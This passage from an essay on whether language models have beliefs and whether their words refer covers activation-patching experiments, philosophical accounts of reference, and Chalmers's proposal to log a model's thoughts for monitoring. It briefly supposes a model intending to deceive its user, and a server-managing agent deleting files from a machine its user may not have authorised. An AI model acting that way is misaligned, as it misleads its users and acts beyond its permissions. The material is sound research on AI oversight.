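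To do this, they took the activations for one token at one layer and inserted them into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They then checked whether the text the model produced mentioned Paris or New York. Repeating this across tokens and layers gave each answer a score:

- belief dominance of an answer = the share of tested activations from which the model produces that answer
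- difference = dominance of the original answer − dominance of the suggested answer

The difference is positive when the original answer dominates. The researchers used 300 factual questions that each model could answer correctly without interference. The median differences for Google's Gemma-3-27B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B included:

| What the model read | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| the question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
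| the wrong answer in an unrelated statement | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| the wrong answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| the wrong answer, credited to an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| the wrong answer, credited to a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| the wrong answer, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Mentioning the wrong answer had much less effect than asserting it, so the score doesn't just measure which words the model has read. The score also changed in a sensible direction with the reliability of the source.

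Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then amplified the activations for the answer that a model was not going to choose. Across factual questions and a harder task about pronouns, this shifted the balance toward that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. They counted any shift in that direction as a success, even if the final answer stayed the same. The result is therefore clearer evidence that these activations influence the answer than that they control it.

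They also tested whether models could monitor these states. After seeing 30 labelled examples, a model had to classify an answer's dominance in its own activations as low, medium or high. On factual questions, the models were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Amplifying the wrong answer inside Gemma raised its share of "high" reports about that answer from 17% to 47%, although the input text was the same. On the pronoun task, Llama did little better than chance.

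Here "belief" means less than it does in philosophy. The method detects a concept, such as Paris, and Chalmers points out that a concept isn't enough for a belief. If the concepts of killing and humans are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The concept of Paris is likewise active when a model denies that Paris is the capital. Averaging over a long stretch of reasoning reduces this problem, but it doesn't show how the concepts combine. We can learn more about that from the value slot and router, but they concern Anna's belief rather than the model's.

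### What would make a representation a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for treating a representation in a language model as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** what researchers decode from it is mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the truth.
- **Coherence:** the decoded beliefs are consistent and don't change when someone rewords a sentence.
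- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding works for different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation in deciding what to output.

Herrmann and Levinstein's own tests show why accuracy isn't enough. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, using statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes must have detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

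Many other properties could do the same, such as being true and easy to check online, or being what most Westerners believe. This is the same problem as in the frog example. But with language models, researchers can write new sentences that have one of these properties and not another, and they can alter a representation to test whether the model uses it. For instance, if the model relies on a representation of "umbrellas keep people dry", pushing that representation towards "false" should make the model recommend something worse for a walk in the rain.

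Herrmann and Levinstein say that reference is not their concern, but researchers can apply their accuracy requirement only if they already know what the sentences are about. To mark "Paris is the capital of France" as true, they must take it to be about Paris and France. This is safe for such facts because everyone uses these names in the same way, but it is a serious problem for "this server is down", which may be true in one office and false in another. A probe could meet all four requirements on a list of general facts, and researchers could still not know which server the model had a belief about.

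### Whether a model's words refer to anything

Researchers usually describe a language model's activations with words that they or the model supply, such as "Paris". If the model's word "Paris" doesn't refer to the city, it is hard to see why the activations that produce it would.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reject a common argument that a language model's words can't refer because the model receives only strings of symbols, and nobody can work out what a symbol refers to from its form. They reply that the strings have histories. If ants crawling over sand traced out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the marks wouldn't be about anyone. But if Luke, a student who has read nothing else about Peano, reads that sentence and texts it to a friend, his message is about Peano, and it is false because Gödel proved the result.

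Luke has never met Peano, and his one substantial belief about him is wrong. When Luke uses the name "Peano", he still refers to Peano, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model trained on sentences that use the name got it in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that whether the model refers to Peano depends on whether it belongs to a community of speakers. They leave open whether it does, and whether it also needs an implicit intention to use words as others do.

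They end with the example of Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only by text on a screen. They think that if Izzy writes about Peano, he refers to Peano. This shows that a speaker can refer to Peano without direct contact with him. It supports the claim about models less strongly, because Izzy is a person and we may be assuming that he has intentions like ours.

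Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history doesn't by itself settle its reference. English speakers' use of "water" traces back to H₂O, but oxygen was present wherever H₂O was, so something else has to explain why "water" refers to the compound and not to one of its elements. Ostertag also points out that Saul Kripke, whose work inspired Mandelkern and Linzen, required a speaker who picks up a name to intend to use it with the same reference. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't refer to the emperor. These are good objections to relying on history alone, though Mandelkern and Linzen don't firmly commit to doing so.

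In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a way to narrow down which part of a model's history matters. They ask what could connect a model's internal states, which are lists of numbers called *vectors*, with the world. On their account, which resembles the teleological theories of the frog, a state refers to something if training selected it for carrying information about that thing and the information guides successful behaviour. Unlike Swampman, a trained model has a history of selection.

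On this account, a model does not need a camera or a robot body to represent the world, and having one does not guarantee that it will. A model that receives images might represent only patterns of pixels, and one trained on text alone might represent the world if doing so helped it predict the text. But *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could be just as successful without referring to anything. Training would not have favoured a representation of Paris over a representation of how people use the word "Paris" if both helped prediction equally.

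Gurnee and Tegmark found that activations in Llama-2 reflect where places are and when events happened. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a match between activations and the world doesn't establish representation, because different models can arrange their internal states similarly while responding to different properties of what they read. It also describes an internalist alternative, in which a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words and concepts. On this view, a model's words could have meaning without reference, but Oscar and his twin would mean the same thing by "water".

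Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, defend a different kind of internalism. They argue that causal histories can explain what names such as "Peano" refer to, but not words like "democracy", and ask what "here", "now" or "us" could refer to in a model's output. A language model has no obvious location, and they deny that it can form intentions about whom to include in "us". They also say that it is people, not words, that refer, and that Luke's message seems to be about Peano because of the reader's own model of the world.

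This is hard to reconcile with their wish to keep calling a model's statements true or false. They give the example of a computer-written biography of Peano, and suggest that the characters a model simulates might count as members of our linguistic community even if the model doesn't. They also think a model's output would obviously mean nothing if the model had learned English entirely from photographs of ant trails that happened to spell out sentences, but Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because those marks would lack the right history.

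Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, take the objection about intentions furthest. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. When a person says this, the speaker's intention determines who each word refers to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have no such intentions, so nothing determines what their sentences mean.

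Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that an intention can be implicit, consisting in how a speaker's internal representations lead to her words. They deny that language models have even implicit intentions, partly because, they say, a model gives "bat" the same vector whether it means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. That is true of the initial vector, but as Herrmann and Levinstein explain, later layers add information from the preceding words, so "bat" will have different activations after a paragraph about cricket than after one about caves. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that training teaches models only to predict tokens. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that representing the truth could be a means of predicting well, just as it helped our ancestors to survive.

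Experiments can therefore help show whether a model has implicit intentions. An intervention like Steele and colleagues' could test whether the activations behind "she" connect the word with Sita or with Maya. If changing that connection reliably changed what the model wrote next, it would be strange to deny that the word had a definite meaning.

New names raise a separate difficulty for the view that a model only passes on meaning from the texts it learned from, as a library or photocopier does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine this view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They think it could hold even when a model writes new sentences, provided that its words have the right causal connection to earlier ones. But suppose that a model managing a network finds an unnamed server and calls it "Heron" in its notes. Nothing in the word's long history connects it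 to that server. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that such cases make sense if models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Some philosophers would grant that a system has these states whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well.

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the view that AI systems can refer to things. They agree with Mandelkern and Linzen that external facts determine what an AI system's outputs are about, but they think existing theories are too closely tied to human speakers and need restating for machines. Ostertag's reading of Kripke suggests that they are right about the need for restatement. If the standard theory requires a human intention at each step, a version for machines has to specify what plays that role in a model. For "Heron", a plausible candidate is the connection through which the model found the server and continues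 to send it commands.

### Chalmers's log of thoughts

Chalmers would like researchers to build a system that lists a model's attitudes as it runs, which he calls *thought logging*. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, the judgement that a certain queen move will probably achieve it, and the resulting goal of making that move. He calls the broader project *propositional interpretability*, because the log must contain whole propositions and the system's attitude to each. For example, a log that mentions an earthquake could be recording the system's belief that one has happened or its goal of causing one.

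Keeping the log doesn't require settling whether models have minds. Chalmers is willing to count a thermostat as having the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees, in a broad sense of "goal". The log could not be complete, since a system might count as believing endless consequences of its beliefs, so it would have to be limited to what is active or important.

Current methods are a long way from reading a model's beliefs and intentions as whole propositions. Researchers must train a probe for each proposition, using examples where they already know the truth. *Sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into millions of simpler features, can reveal concepts nobody was looking for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but seldom whole propositions. A model's written reasoning already consists of propositions, but it may leave out or misdescribe what led to the answer. A method by Feng and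 colleagues comes closer. It finds names and countries in the activations and works out which belong together, giving results like "LivesIn(Greg, Italy)". Singh and Asher's Honesty test requires this sort of structure.

Chalmers accepts that externalism makes the project harder, since an interpreter would need to know about a system's environment as well as its computations. He proposes three ways to deal with this:

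- include facts about the environment in what the interpreter has to work with
- record only narrow content
- use environmental facts where they are available, and otherwise replace words like "water" with descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here"

He thinks the descriptions usually lose little explanatory power. That seems right for predicting what a system will do next. But as with Amy's and Ben's offices, a description that contains "here" still needs an anchor before anyone can tell whether the belief is true.

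### The same activations at two servers

Suppose Amy in Austin and Ben in Boston each use a copy of the same model to look after a server. Both type "this server is slow, please fix it". In each office a monitoring tool reports that the disk is 97% full, and the copy decides to delete old log files. The two copies have read the same text and made the same random choices, if any, so their activations are identical at every step.

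But Ben's monitoring tool still reports on a server that his company replaced last month, while the model's commands go to the new one, which has plenty of space.

| | Austin | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | the same | the same |
| "The user" | Amy | Ben |
| Source of the disk reading | Austin server | old Boston server |
| Machine that receives commands | Austin server | new Boston server |
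| "This server's disk is nearly full" | true | false of the new server |
| Effect of deleting the files | frees space that Amy needs | removes files for no benefit |

A perfect thought log based on activations would give the same entries for both copies. With u for the user and s for the server, it might read:

- belief: [: wants-faster(u, s)]
- belief: [: nearly-full(s)]
- intention: [: without-old-logs(s)]

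For Austin, an interpreter can complete the log by assigning Amy to u and the Austin server to s. For Boston, u is Ben, but s is connected to two machines. The model's information came from one, and its action will affect the other, as when Kermit saw Henry but caught George. No probe could detect this mismatch, because the activations are the same as in Austin, where the information and the action involve the same server.

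An interpreter therefore has to record several things besides the activations:

- who is using the account that the model treats as "the user", and when that person changes
- which machine each reading came from, and at what time
- which machine each command reached
- what names such as "web-01" referred to on that network at that time

Replacing "this server" with a name wouldn't remove the need for such records, because two companies can both have a machine called "web-01". Similarly, the fictional target in one of Anthropic's tests shared its name with a real company. But for words like "disk" and "file", one account of how the model learned them is enough for both offices.

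These records also suggest an answer to Baggio and Murphy's question about "here". A model stored as a file isn't anywhere in particular, but a running copy receives information from some machines and sends commands to others. In Austin these connections lead to the same server, so "this server" clearly refers to that one, regardless of which building houses the computer running the model.

For some purposes, the activations are enough. If a log showed an intention to deceive the user, Amy and Ben would both want to stop the model, and an engineer could do so without knowing who the user was. The engineer could also predict from the activations that both copies will issue the same command, but couldn't tell from them whether a copy is about to delete files from a machine that its user allowed it to touch.

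Records are needed even more when a model keeps notes. Suppose Amy's copy writes "this server is nearly full, delete old logs weekly" in a file, and a colleague moves the file to another machine. A new copy that reads the note will naturally take "this server" to mean the machine it is now running on. Like the belief about the football on the lawn, the note would have to change to keep its original content, here to "the Austin server". An interpreter who has only the new copy's activations can't tell that the wording should have changed.
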